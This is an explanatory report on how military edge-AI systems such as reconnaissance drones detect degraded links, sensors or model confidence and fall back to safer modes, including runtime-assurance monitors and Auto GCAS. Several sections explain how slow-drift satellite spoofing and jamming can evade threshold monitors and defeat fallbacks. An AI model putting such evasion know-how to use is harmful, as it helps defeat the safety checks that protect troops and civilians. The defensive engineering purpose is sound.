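# Graceful Degradation and Fail-Safe Fallback in Military Edge AI

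## What does it mean for military AI in the field to fail safely?

Edge AI runs on a device in the field rather than in a distant data centre. In military use, the device may be a drone, a ground vehicle, a radar, a munition or a field computer. Each depends on a radio link to the people in charge, satellite navigation, a clear view of the scene and a model that can handle whatever is in front of the camera, and it can lose any of these. When one falls below the level the designers planned for, the system is in degraded conditions. The fallback is the behaviour, software or human procedure it then switches to, and the trigger is the measured condition that causes the switch.

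A small reconnaissance drone might scout for a gun battery, using an onboard recognition model to detect vehicles in images from its downward-facing camera. For each vehicle, it sends the battery's command post a mark, which consists of a label such as "armoured vehicle", a position and a time. An officer compares the mark with a picture and decides whether to fire. The drone is unarmed, but its errors can kill people because the guns fire at the position it reports.

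### Why armies want AI on the device

Developers train models in data centres because training takes large amounts of data and computing power. Running a trained model on new data, called inference, takes far less. A model for one narrow job can fit on a processor small enough for a drone, according to *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the older arrangement CSIS describes, the drone streams video to a command node dozens of miles away, where algorithms scan it for threats, and the node sends target data to the artillery. With the recognition model on board, the drone no longer has to send raw video over that distance.

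Armies have several reasons to want local processing. An enemy can jam the video link, as both sides do in Ukraine. Video also fills networks, while a mark is only a line of text. Ukrainian soldiers produce more than 600 terabytes of data a day, an average of over 55 gigabits per second, based on a US Army signal officer's figure in DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission*. Local processing also saves the seconds that a round trip to the command node takes.

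The remaining reason is that radios give away positions. The same officer warned that every antenna, every cable on the ground and even the heat of a generator can bring enemy fire within minutes. The US Army used to run large tented command posts with clusters of satellite dishes, and its doctrine writers now call that setup "suicidal" against a modern adversary, according to DefenseScoop's *Hiding in the spectrum*. A post that receives marks instead of video can operate with fewer and weaker transmissions.

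The most capable models will probably need computing power outside the drone, and so a link that an enemy can jam, while models small enough to run on board can do less. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, forecasts that militaries will combine the two. A jammed drone is therefore likely to be left with the weaker model, which matters for every task the fallback relies on that model to do. One partial solution is a network that joins up whatever connections a unit brings, so that AI tools keep working without the cloud. US Marines are looking at such networks, as Tucker (2026) reported in *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*.

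### What "denied, disrupted, intermittent and limited" means in practice

Military writers use the abbreviation DDIL for bad communications. The Atlantic Council's *AI and Edge Continuum Memo* (2023) expands it as "denied, disrupted, intermittent, and limited-bandwidth", while other authors use "degraded" or "disconnected" for one of the first two words. All these versions describe much the same conditions: nothing gets through, messages arrive late and damaged, the link comes and goes, or the link holds but carries very little.

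Enemy action is only one possible cause of lost communications. Chan, Santry and Hawkins, in *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments*, add terrain, weather-like interference and technical faults. Their example is a platoon leader who must report a position by radio every minute from an area with patchy coverage. When reports fail, the leader can try another radio or go through a unit with a better connection. If the platoon is keeping silent, software at headquarters can estimate where it probably is. The commander's map then stays full, but part of it is a guess. Units already rank their communication methods for such cases in a PACE plan (primary, alternate, contingency, emergency) and move to the next method when the current one becomes unusable.

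Chan and colleagues also separate planned gaps in contact from unplanned ones. If commanders know that a unit will go silent to hide, or that a drone will fly behind a mountain, they can delegate authority beforehand for the time it is out of contact. If a gap is short, they argue, it may be best to carry on in a degraded state until it ends. The battery's drone does not need to react when a ridge on a known route blocks its radio for forty seconds, but forty seconds of silence over open ground may mean jamming. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a set of recommendations for engineers and programme managers, calls for machines that can tell planned gaps from unplanned ones. The loss of connection between an uncrewed vehicle and its operator, planned or not, is usually called lost link.

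### Fail-safe, graceful degradation and fail-operational

In a fail-safe design, a failure puts the system in its least harmful state. The air brake on a train is a familiar example. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if a pipe leaks or a carriage breaks loose, the pressure falls and the brakes come on, even if nobody has noticed the fault.

Graceful degradation means losing functions step by step as conditions worsen, so that the most important ones last longest. On a poor connection, for example, the picture in a video call coarsens and then freezes, but the voices carry on. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on drone computing, describes graceful degradation as critical for drones because sensor failures, lost communications and flat batteries are inevitable.

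A fail-operational system keeps doing its task after a failure, usually at reduced performance. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine flies to an airport on the other. This costs more than the train's solution because someone has to build, carry and maintain the second engine.

One machine may need all three. The drone's flight controls should be fail-operational, because a drone without them falls. Its reporting can degrade gracefully, from video to still pictures to text. Its marking should be fail-safe, so that the drone sends no mark if the position becomes doubtful.

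### What can fall, and how a system can respond

Connectivity, sensor quality and confidence can each fall while the other two hold. Connectivity is the communication link between the machine and people. Sensor quality is the quality of the raw measurements, including those from the satellite-navigation receiver. Confidence here means how much the model's output should be trusted for the scene in view.

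Sensors often degrade without an obvious failure. *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (Panda and Guo, 2026) addresses small drones in cities, where buildings block or reflect satellite signals and measurements arrive late. The receiver still produces a position, but it is wrong, and the errors persist from one moment to the next, so they do not simply average out. The method continually estimates how far to trust the receiver and weights its measurements accordingly when combining them with data from the onboard motion sensors. On the battery's drone, an unnoticed error of this sort would shift every mark sideways, even with a perfect link and a sharp camera image.

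Confidence can fall even when the equipment is working properly. A farmer's tractor under a tarpaulin may not resemble anything in the training data, yet the model may still label it a vehicle to target. The US Department of Defense lists this mismatch between training data and real mission data among its concerns about autonomous systems.

The responses fall into four families: defer, simplify, hand back to people, and stop.

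Deferral means holding an action until a person or a restored connection can confirm it. Killcommons, in *Edge-Enabled Multimodal Clinical Workflows Under DIL Operational Constraints*, describes a version for field medicine. When the network drops, models on the local computer continue processing scans, while non-critical updates wait in a queue for reconnection. Medical records can tolerate this delay, but a vehicle's marked position soon goes out of date. If the vehicle is moving at 30 kilometres an hour, a mark that has waited twenty minutes may be ten kilometres out. Chan and colleagues stress time stamps because badly merged position reports can show movement that never happened, and the US Department of Defense suggests a limit on how long an undelivered message stays valid. Without such a limit, deferral only postpones the danger until reconnection, when the outdated positions are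 delivered.

To simplify is to drop to a less ambitious way of working. In runtime assurance, for instance, a monitor lets a complex controller act until it detects a threat to safety, then gives control to a simpler, verified one. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) sets out a whole ladder for a group of drones:

- With all links up, the swarm adapts its strategy as a whole.
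- When links between groups fail, it keeps the last known strategy and coordinates only within connected subgroups.
- When coordination inside a group fails, each drone follows behaviour learned in training, with its parameters frozen.
- A drone with no communication, no satellite navigation and poor sensors falls back on a basic behaviour tree (a preset structure of checks and actions) and a controller that still adjusts itself in flight.

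The lowest fallback level is open to objection because it allows adjustment in a completely isolated drone, which nobody can check. The US Department of Defense recommends that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. If the adjustment affects safety, freezing it at this level too would be more cautious.

Handing the decision back to a person is a suitable response when the system's confidence falls. The US Department of Defense describes a model with set confidence boundaries, where the system rejects any prediction outside them and can call for human intervention. The drone could send the officer a picture of the tarpaulin for a decision, but this requires a working link. When connectivity and confidence both fall, the drone can only defer the mark or drop it.

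Stopping means ceasing a function, which need not mean ceasing to move. A drone that stops marking can go on flying.

### Four modes for one drone

Designers often put such choices in a table of modes so that operators know beforehand what the machine will do. The illustrative entries below apply the ideas above to the battery's drone and are not taken from an actual system.

| Mode | What still works | What the drone may do | What it may not do |
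|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully connected | Link and satellite navigation | Search, send marks with live pictures, accept new orders; an officer confirms each mark | Pass a mark to the guns without confirmation |
| 2. Link weak or intermittent | Some messages; satellite navigation | Send marks as text with a still picture, most urgent first; store the rest with time stamps | Begin a search that nobody has approved |
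| 3. Link lost | Satellite navigation, camera | Finish the approved search within a set time, store marks, then fly to a preset recovery point | Enter a new area; present old marks as current after reconnection |
| 4. Link and navigation both lost | Camera, motion sensors, compass | Steer by camera and motion sensors towards a recovery area, or land | Produce positions for the guns |

The drone stops marking before it stops flying because marking needs the most accuracy. A slightly wrong position is tolerable for a drone flying home but not for artillery. The table has no separate row for confidence because confidence can fall in any mode. In the first two modes, the drone sends a doubtful mark to the officer as a question; in the third, it stores the mark as unconfirmed.

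The step from mode 3 to mode 4 has a risk that is easy to overlook. If a drone responds to a lost link by flying home on satellite navigation, a jammer that covers both signals disables the normal system and its fallback at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The drone may then go straight from mode 1 to mode 4, even though a table suggests that it would pass through each mode in turn.

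An armed drone would need another column. The cautious entry is a no-strike default, which means the weapon does not attack unless it has a valid, positive authorisation. American bomber crews followed a similar rule in the Cold War. They waited at a point outside Soviet airspace and did not arm their bombs or fly on until they received a second order. The entry also depends on the kind of weapon. US policy distinguishes a semi-autonomous weapon, meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, from an autonomous weapon, which once activated can select and engage targets without further operator action. Many drones now have terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight, often after jamming has cut the operator's link. For these drones, the entry depends on whether an authorisation given before the jamming still counts.

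### Why no single state is safe for every system

A stationary train is safer than a moving one, with a few exceptions such as a fire in a tunnel, so railway engineers can use stopping as the fail-safe response at every point of the journey. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it must be fail-operational, meaning it can keep working after a fault, until it reaches a fail-safe state on the ground.

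Air defence is harder still, because stopping can harm someone, and the least harmful response to the same fault depends on the situation. Suppose a radar can no longer reliably tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Holding fire does almost no harm on a quiet night, but during a missile raid it leaves the people below undefended. If friendly aircraft are flying home through the same sky, continuing to fire may be the worse error.

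Safety and reliability are separate properties, and a designer can trade one for the other. Vardanega (2009) notes in *Real-time systems*, a set of university lecture slides, that the only safe aeroplane is, in many ways, one that never takes off, and that measures that make a weapon more likely to fire when required may also make accidental detonation more likely. In war, an opponent will look for such tradeoffs and exploit them, for example by jamming a system that stops when jammed.

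The US Department of Defense defines a state as safe if its risk is acceptable given the system's mode and surroundings. Armed weapons are unsafe in storage and transport, but safe, "except to the enemy", when the system is engaging a target. The definition is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which risks are acceptable in each mode.

The department gives examples of how poor decisions turn out. In one, an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped, and the boat went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch would have served better. In another, an aircraft is ordered to fire just before it loses its link, and its lost-link instruction is to return to base. When the link comes back, its weapons are energised and the order is old. The department says aircraft and weapons should default to the planned or expected state, but this helps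 only if the planners anticipated the situation.

Even for the unarmed drone, the safe state changes during a single flight. Over its own lines, landing in the nearest field is reasonable. A few kilometres further on, landing would give the enemy a working drone with its stored marks aboard, so the battery's crew may prefer that it fly home with poor navigation or crash in a place they chose beforehand.

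## How does a system detect that its link, sensors or model can no longer be relied on?

A drone can switch to its crew's chosen safe state only if some measurement shows that conditions have deteriorated too far. Most triggers fire when a number crosses a threshold. The number may be the seconds since the last message, the distance between two position estimates, or a model's confidence score. Every trigger misses some failures and sometimes fires when nothing is wrong.

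### Links: heartbeats and timeouts

Many small drones and their ground stations exchange messages in an open format called MAVLink. Each side regularly sends a short message, called a heartbeat, to show that it is present. According to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, each side of a radio link typically sends one heartbeat a second and treats the other as disconnected after four or five are missed.

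The length of the timeout is a compromise. A drone under manual control follows the last commands it received until the timeout expires, so PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, advises a short timeout. The drone then holds its position for a separate delay while it waits for the link to return. Operators can lengthen this delay for long-range flights, where brief dropouts are common. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, from the manual of another open-source autopilot, describes a short and a long timeout, each with its own action. With these settings, the battery's drone could circle when a ridge blocks its radio and fly home only if the link is still down after the long timeout.

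A timeout detects silence but cannot identify whether the cause is jamming, a ridge, a broken antenna or something else. Heartbeats can also continue after the rest of a program has frozen, if the part that sends them runs independently. MAVSDK's *Heartbeat Watchdog*, from the guide to a programming library for MAVLink, describes a feature that stops the heartbeats unless the main application keeps confirming that it is running. The feature is off by default. Even when the application is working, a heartbeat proves only that a very small message can get through, and the same link may be too poor to carry a picture to the officer.

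### Navigation: measured against predicted position

An autopilot does not have to take a satellite position on trust. Its navigation software, usually a Kalman filter, uses the motion sensors to predict where the drone should be. When a satellite position arrives, the filter compares the two:

test ratio = |measured position − predicted position| ÷ (g × σ)

Here σ is the expected error, which combines the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement, and g is the number of standard deviations the designer allows. If the prediction is uncertain by 2 metres and the measurement by 1.5 metres, σ is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres, and setting g to 5 gives a limit of 12.5 metres. The filter uses a measured position 10 metres from the prediction, where the ratio is 0.8, but rejects one 30 metres away, where the ratio is 2.4. With good sensors the ratio typically stays below 0.3 in flight, according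 to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*.

Abandoning a flight requires more evidence than rejecting one measurement. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* triggers when two of three values (for compass, position and velocity) stay above a threshold for one second, and by default a drone in an autonomous mode then lands. Raising the threshold towards 1.0 reduces false triggers, but a drone with a bad compass will fly further away before it lands. Lowering it to 0.6 speeds up the response, but a sharp manoeuvre may then trigger a landing.

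This test is good at catching jumps, but a spoofer (a transmitter that imitates satellite signals) can avoid them by moving the false position slowly. At 5 centimetres a second, the error reaches 30 metres in ten minutes. Each new position still lies close to the prediction because the earlier false positions have shifted the prediction too. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that such attacks mimic natural drift and can escape threshold-based monitors. Unlike a jammed receiver, which loses the signal, a spoofed receiver can still report a full set of satellites and a good fix.

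Slow drift can be detected because its small errors all point the same way. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) tested a monitor that smooths the differences between measured and predicted position over time. In simulation, with the threshold set at a 5% false-alarm level, it caught all 20 attacks at each of four drift rates from 2 to 20 centimetres a second. With only 20 runs per rate, the true detection rate could be as low as 84%. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, looked for changes over time in the values that a drone's learned navigation program assigns to its situation. Their detector raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer attacks than conventional ones.

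The filter can also end up accepting a false signal that persists, because its own prediction worsens with time and it cannot reject satellite data indefinitely. ArduPilot resets its estimate to the satellite position if the disagreement lasts long enough, usually about seven seconds. PX4 has two settings. The default is designed for conditions where satellite navigation is generally reliable and will recover, so the filter resets to the satellite position when it has no other source of position. The other is designed for conditions where the signal may be gone indefinitely, and it avoids a reset while any other source of position or velocity remains. The second is the better choice for the battery's drone. Neither setting helps if the crew switches the drone on inside a spoofed area, because the software then has no earlier position for comparison, and someone has to notice that the map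 shows the drone in the wrong place.

### Perception: confidence, unfamiliar images and disagreement

A detection model gives each object it reports a confidence score, and the designer sets the threshold that score must meet. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the threshold for a standard road-scene detector on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With the same threshold, it missed 28–36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, more than any officer could review from a drone. The misses are worse for a fallback trigger, because an object the model never reports has no score to check.

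A model can also be confidently wrong, as with the tractor under its tarpaulin, so designers add tests for unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists typical causes of unfamiliar data: a model trained on daytime images is used at night, a camera starts to blur, or fog is thicker than planned for. The paper also points out that a model can perform poorly on some inputs that resemble its training data, which these tests would not flag.

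Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much such tests catch. Their model finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they put three monitors around it:

- A rule-based monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude fit a normal approach.
- An appearance monitor checks whether brightness, colour saturation, detail and the amount of edges lie within the range of the training images.
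- An internal monitor compares values inside the model with those it produced for correct detections.

The model made errors on 20% of the 2,212 ordinary test images. Together the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected correct readings on 31% of all the images. When the researchers added heavy fog, the appearance monitor caught nearly every error by rejecting about 95% of the images. It was detecting the fog, so its rejections gave little indication of which answers were wrong. Under the heaviest noise, the model failed on 82% of images, and the internal monitor caught only about one in seventeen of those errors.

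Military radar images give a similar result. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a study by US Navy and Air Force researchers with an industry co-author, tested classifiers trained on simulated images of vehicles with heavy noise added. The test flagged new images that lay far from the training images in the model's internal representation. Across four versions of the classifier, it flagged 48–92% of simulated images without the noise, although the classifiers got 91–99% of them right. It flagged only 16–32% of real radar images, on which accuracy was lower, at 69–87%. Within the real set, the classifiers did worse on flagged images than on the others, but a commander could not use the share of flagged images to judge how well the classifier was working.

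Other recent work also finds missed failures and needless alarms. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports that light fog is hard to detect because it barely changes the image, although detection improves as the effect on performance grows. *Do You Know the Way?* (2025) notes that off-road robots that treat unfamiliar ground as unsafe may avoid ground they could cross. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tested existing tools on overhead imagery and found that real-time checks may be only modestly accurate.

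The most favourable result comes from Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026). Sentinel detected over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real handling tasks by checking whether a robot's successive actions were consistent and using a vision-language model to assess progress on the task. However, a small drone may lack the computing power to run a vision-language model, and a high detection rate is useful only if false alarms are rare.

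*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) observes that developers usually fit failure monitors before deployment and then freeze them. The paper proposes updating part of the monitor after each task, based on whether the robot succeeded. This could help in a theatre where conditions differ from those in the training data, but it conflicts with the US Department of Defense's advice to validate newly learned behaviour before use.

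Designers can also compare one sensor with another. PX4 can run several navigation filters side by side, each on a different combination of motion sensor and compass, and select the most consistent one. This exposes a sensor whose readings have stuck or jumped, a fault that a single filter may not compensate for. Comparison fails when the same cause affects both sensors. A spoofer can give two satellite receivers the same false position, and fog can blind two cameras.

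### How false alarms add up

A monitor that is right almost every time can still be a nuisance, because it makes so many checks. At ten checks a second, it makes 36,000 in an hour. If one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the expected number is 3.6 an hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of an hour with none is

(1 − 0.0001)^36,000 ≈ e^(−3.6) ≈ 0.027,

or about 3%. If a real failure occurs once in 100 flying hours, the monitor will raise about 360 false alarms for each real one.

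Real monitors often make far more than one error in 10,000 checks. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) compared four methods of detecting damaged propeller blades. When the methods were set to catch 80% of the damage, the best had a false-alarm rate of 20% and the others 42–71%. Another setting in the paper, with a 5% false-alarm rate, caught 81% of the lighter damage and 93% of the heavier. At ten checks a second, even a 5% rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

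The usual remedy is to require several alarms in a row before switching. If errors are independent, the chance that three given checks all give false alarms is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. Requiring three alarms in a row then reduces the expected number of false switches from 3.6 an hour to about one in 28 million hours.

Requiring three alarms in a row delays the switch. The third alarm comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and often later because monitors miss some real faults. If a monitor catches a fault on 80% of checks, three alarms in a row take nearly five checks on average, or about half a second. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers almost 10 metres in that time. A fault that shows up only on every other check would never trigger the switch.

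The enormous gain also depends on the checks failing independently, which they rarely do. Two camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart show the same tarpaulin in the same light. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check. The average is still 3.6 false alarms an hour, but they now arrive in bursts of about ten, or 0.36 bursts an hour. Since 81% of bursts last for at least three checks, the three-check rule cuts false switches only from 0.36 to 0.29 an hour, about a fifth. Waiting longer than a typical burst helps but adds delay. Designers can also combine checks that fail for different reasons, which works better than repeating the same check.

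### Why returning takes stronger evidence than leaving

A system with a single threshold can switch back and forth between modes. If the drone abandons satellite navigation when the test ratio rises above 0.8 and resumes it as soon as the ratio falls below 0.8, a value wavering between 0.79 and 0.81 could change the mode several times a second. Engineers prevent this by setting separate thresholds for leaving and returning, with a gap between them called hysteresis. The drone might abandon satellite navigation after the ratio has stayed above 0.8 for one second, and resume it only after the ratio has stayed below 0.5 for ten seconds.

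Another reason is that the drone is less able to check the signal when it returns. Whatever caused the failure may still be nearby, and the drone's own estimate has been drifting. In *EKF3*, a thread on ArduPilot's user forum, one user describes drones that flew steadily on camera-based navigation while satellite signals were unavailable. When the signals came back, the position could be wrong by about 300 metres. The filter appeared to accept it anyway, and the jump led to a loss of stability or a failsafe. A reply in *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, on the PX4 forum, explains a mechanism that would produce this. The longer the filter rejects satellite data, the more uncertainty it assigns to its own prediction, and the larger the error it will accept when the signal returns.

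PX4 uses satellite data only after it has passed a set of quality checks for ten seconds. The checks require, among other things, at least six satellites and an estimated horizontal error below 3 metres. The receiver supplies these figures, so a capable spoofer could satisfy the checks. In the stricter of its two settings, PX4 also compares the returning satellite position with the drone's own estimate and treats the satellite data as faulty if the two are too far apart. After a long flight without satellites, this can reject good data because the drone's own estimate may be wrong. A strict test for leaving fallback also keeps a healthy system there for longer, and how much that matters depends on what the system can't do in fallback.

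### A failure detector for a taxiing aircraft

The triggers described so far detect unusual inputs or model uncertainty. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, built one that checks whether the aircraft as a whole is heading for an accident. In a flight simulator, a Cessna taxis at 5 metres a second with a camera on its right wing. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the centreline, and a simple formula turns those estimates into steering. Leaving the runway counts as a failure.

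The researchers began by mapping the starting states that lead to failure. For a starting position and heading x, they defined

V(x) = the smallest value, over the next 10 seconds, of the distance to the runway edge,

with the distance counting as negative off the runway. A starting state is unsafe if V(x) is zero or less. They trained a second neural network to approximate V from about a million sampled states, covering different times of day and cloud conditions. The work took about 15 hours, while they estimated that simulating every run would have taken 70 days.

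They used this map to label images automatically, rendering the camera's view from random states and marking each image as a failure if its state was unsafe. They then trained an image classifier as the failure detector on 240,000 of these images, from three runways in the morning and at night. They set its threshold using a separate calibration set and a statistical method called conformal prediction, aiming to catch 99.5% of failures. The detector fires when it estimates the probability of failure at about 2% or more. The method's guarantee holds only for new images that resemble the calibration set, so the researchers also tested the detector on evening images and on two new runways.

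| Runway | In the training data? | Failures caught (clear / overcast) | All images classified correctly (clear / overcast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | Yes | 99.5% / 98.3% | 90.5% / 94.8% |
| Atlanta | Yes | 99.9% / 99.8% | 94.3% / 97.9% |
| Eielson | Yes | 99.2% / 98.7% | 98.8% / 98.9% |
| Newark | No | 98.1% / 98.8% | 89.0% / 91.1% |
| San Francisco | No | 99.9% / 99.9% | 72.3% / 70.1% |

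The detector caught 99.2% of failures on average, slightly below the target. At San Francisco it misclassified nearly 30% of images, and almost all of these errors were false alarms.

The fallback is gentle enough to tolerate false alarms. Each flagged image reduces the aircraft's speed by only 0.01 metres a second, and the normal controller resumes at the first image the detector classifies as safe. A full stop from 5 metres a second takes 500 flagged images, or 20 seconds at 25 images a second. A drone that landed as soon as its fallback was triggered would need a less sensitive detector.

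The detector and fallback reduced the share of unsafe starting states by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. Some of the remaining unsafe states are probably unrecoverable, because an aircraft that starts too close to the edge and points outwards has little room to correct. The extra computation slowed the system from 33 to 25 cycles a second, which the researchers considered acceptable for real-time use.

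More familiar triggers matched the real failures less well. One flagged images on which the neural network's estimate was badly wrong. But the aircraft often recovered from large errors, while small ones sometimes built up until it left the runway. Another used five versions of the network and flagged images on which they disagreed. In some dangerous states all five confidently gave wrong answers, and in some harmless ones they disagreed.

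The detector still performed poorly near the border between safe and unsafe states, where two nearly identical images can lead to different outcomes. It also did poorly on a test runway whose yellow lines interfered with the steering network, because no training runway had such lines. The method depends on a simulator that can reproduce what the camera will see. For a taxiing aircraft, that means runways whose layout is known in advance, but a reconnaissance drone would need simulated smoke, camouflage and bomb damage that its designers may never have seen.

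## How does a simpler controller take over from the AI?

A trigger helps only if the fallback can still prevent an accident when it takes over. Engineers can sometimes prove this beforehand for a vehicle's motion. The proof covers only the fallback and the rule for switching to it, so it holds even if the AI that normally steers is too complex to verify.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than today's AI. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to install new control software on machines without stopping them. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents their solution, which keeps trusted software ready to take over if the new software malfunctions.

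*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) makes the general case for backing up a complex program with a simple one, using the example of sorting a list. A fast new sorting program may contain errors, but it is easy to check that its output is in order and contains all the original items. If the check fails, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead, so the final result is correct even when the new program is wrong. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, which Sha supervised, describes the benefit as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

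A sorting program can be checked after it has finished, because nobody has used the list yet. A drone's command moves the drone, so the check has to come first. Runtime assurance applies the Simplex idea to machines like this, with four parts:

- **The high-performance controller** does the task well, but nobody has verified it. Here it is the AI.
- **The backup controller** is simpler, and engineers have verified it. It may do no more than brake, climb or land.
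- **The monitor** estimates the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, and predicts the effect of the AI's next command.
- **The switching rule** determines whether the AI's command or the backup's reaches the motors.

This cycle repeats many times a second. Many designs return control to the AI once the danger has passed, while in others the switch is permanent.

### The switching rule

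The rule depends on a set of states, usually called the recoverable set, from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe. A set R is recoverable if it meets two conditions:

1. No state in R is itself unsafe.
2. From any state in R, the backup's command leads to another state in R.

If x is the current state, u is the AI's command and f(x, u) is the state that would follow, the rule is:

accept u if f(x, u) lies in R; otherwise use the backup's command.

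*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves that a vehicle that starts in R never reaches an unsafe state under this scheme. The rule lets the monitor accept the AI's command only if the next state is in R, and when the backup acts instead, the second condition keeps the next state in R. The same argument applies at every later step. The proof assumes nothing about the AI, so it holds even if the AI issues random commands.

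Many designs use a weaker rule that requires only that a command lead to a safe next state. Miller and colleagues show with a three-state example why this can fail. The AI moves from the starting state to a second safe state, but from there every command, including the backup's, leads to an accident. The monitor detects the problem too late for the backup to prevent the accident.

A drone flying at a wall shows the difference in metres. Suppose it flies at v = 20 metres a second, and its backup can brake at a = 5 metres a second squared. The braking distance is

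v² ÷ 2a = 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the backup needs half a second to take effect, the drone covers another 10 metres first, so the AI must give up control 50 metres from the wall. In practice the handover comes slightly earlier, because the monitor applies the rule to the drone's next state. With ten checks a second, the drone moves 2 metres between checks. At 51 metres, the monitor rejects a command to fly on because the drone would be 49 metres from the wall at the next check.

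A monitor that only checked for a collision within the next two seconds would not react until the wall was 40 metres away. After the half-second delay, the drone would have 30 metres left to brake and would hit the wall at 10 metres a second. Checking 2.5 seconds ahead would be enough when flying at 20 metres a second, but at 30 metres a second the drone needs 105 metres to stop and would cover 75 in that time.

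The same formula shows how the drone should behave as conditions worsen. If fog cuts the distance at which the drone can detect a wall to 30 metres, it can still fly safely, but at no more than 15 metres a second. Slowing down to stay protected is a very simple form of graceful degradation.

The guarantee holds only if the figures behind it are correct. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 60 metres to stop, and one that switches at 50 metres will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second. A spoofed position can cause a common-cause failure by giving both the AI and the monitor the wrong distance to the wall. Designers can allow for such errors by switching earlier, but this reduces the space in which the AI can operate.

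In April 2026, the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed US fighter prototype, crashed shortly after take-off because its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the autopilot was a newly designed, high-performance one. Simplex supervises this kind of component, but a backup that used the same wrong weight might have failed too.

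### The system that pulls fighters out of dives

The best-known system of this kind in military service, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. It takes control of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that pilots may be unconscious from the forces of a hard turn, disoriented, or too busy with a target to notice the ground.

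The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, rolling upright and pulling up hard. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain and takes control only when the path's margin above the ground is about to disappear. It then flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot. This is the same switching rule, with the pilot in place of the AI.

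The system waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose. An early recovery could ruin an attack or pull the aircraft into another one in the formation. Pilots who had experienced a few early recoveries would want to turn the system off, and then it couldn't prevent any collisions. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, states the second requirement as activating only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The pilot can also override the system, according to Defence Blog.

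Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived because the software took over, in one case at about 2,600 feet. A warning would not have helped either of them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) notes that the US Navy's existing system on those jets only warns the pilot. The Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on both, according to Aviation Week. The Israeli news site Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reported in December that Israel is also buying a system for its F-16s that can take control to prevent a crash.

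The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, the highest count from the Air Force itself. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither count is dated, and both may leave out other aircraft types. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* lists three F-22s as well as 12 F-16s. The laboratory also reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, though the 98% is the developer's estimate rather than a count of actual saves.

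Auto GCAS has unusually favourable conditions. The ground does not move and has been mapped, one type of manoeuvre covers most emergencies, and the recovery needs no camera or learned model. The AI on a small drone rarely works in such a well-mapped setting.

### Learning when to switch

For many vehicles, engineers cannot calculate the recoverable set exactly, so they use a smaller set that they know is safe, and the backup takes over more often than necessary. Even an exact set can be too strict, because the rule forbids the AI to leave it briefly when it could return without harm. Researchers have therefore tried to learn when to switch by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning.

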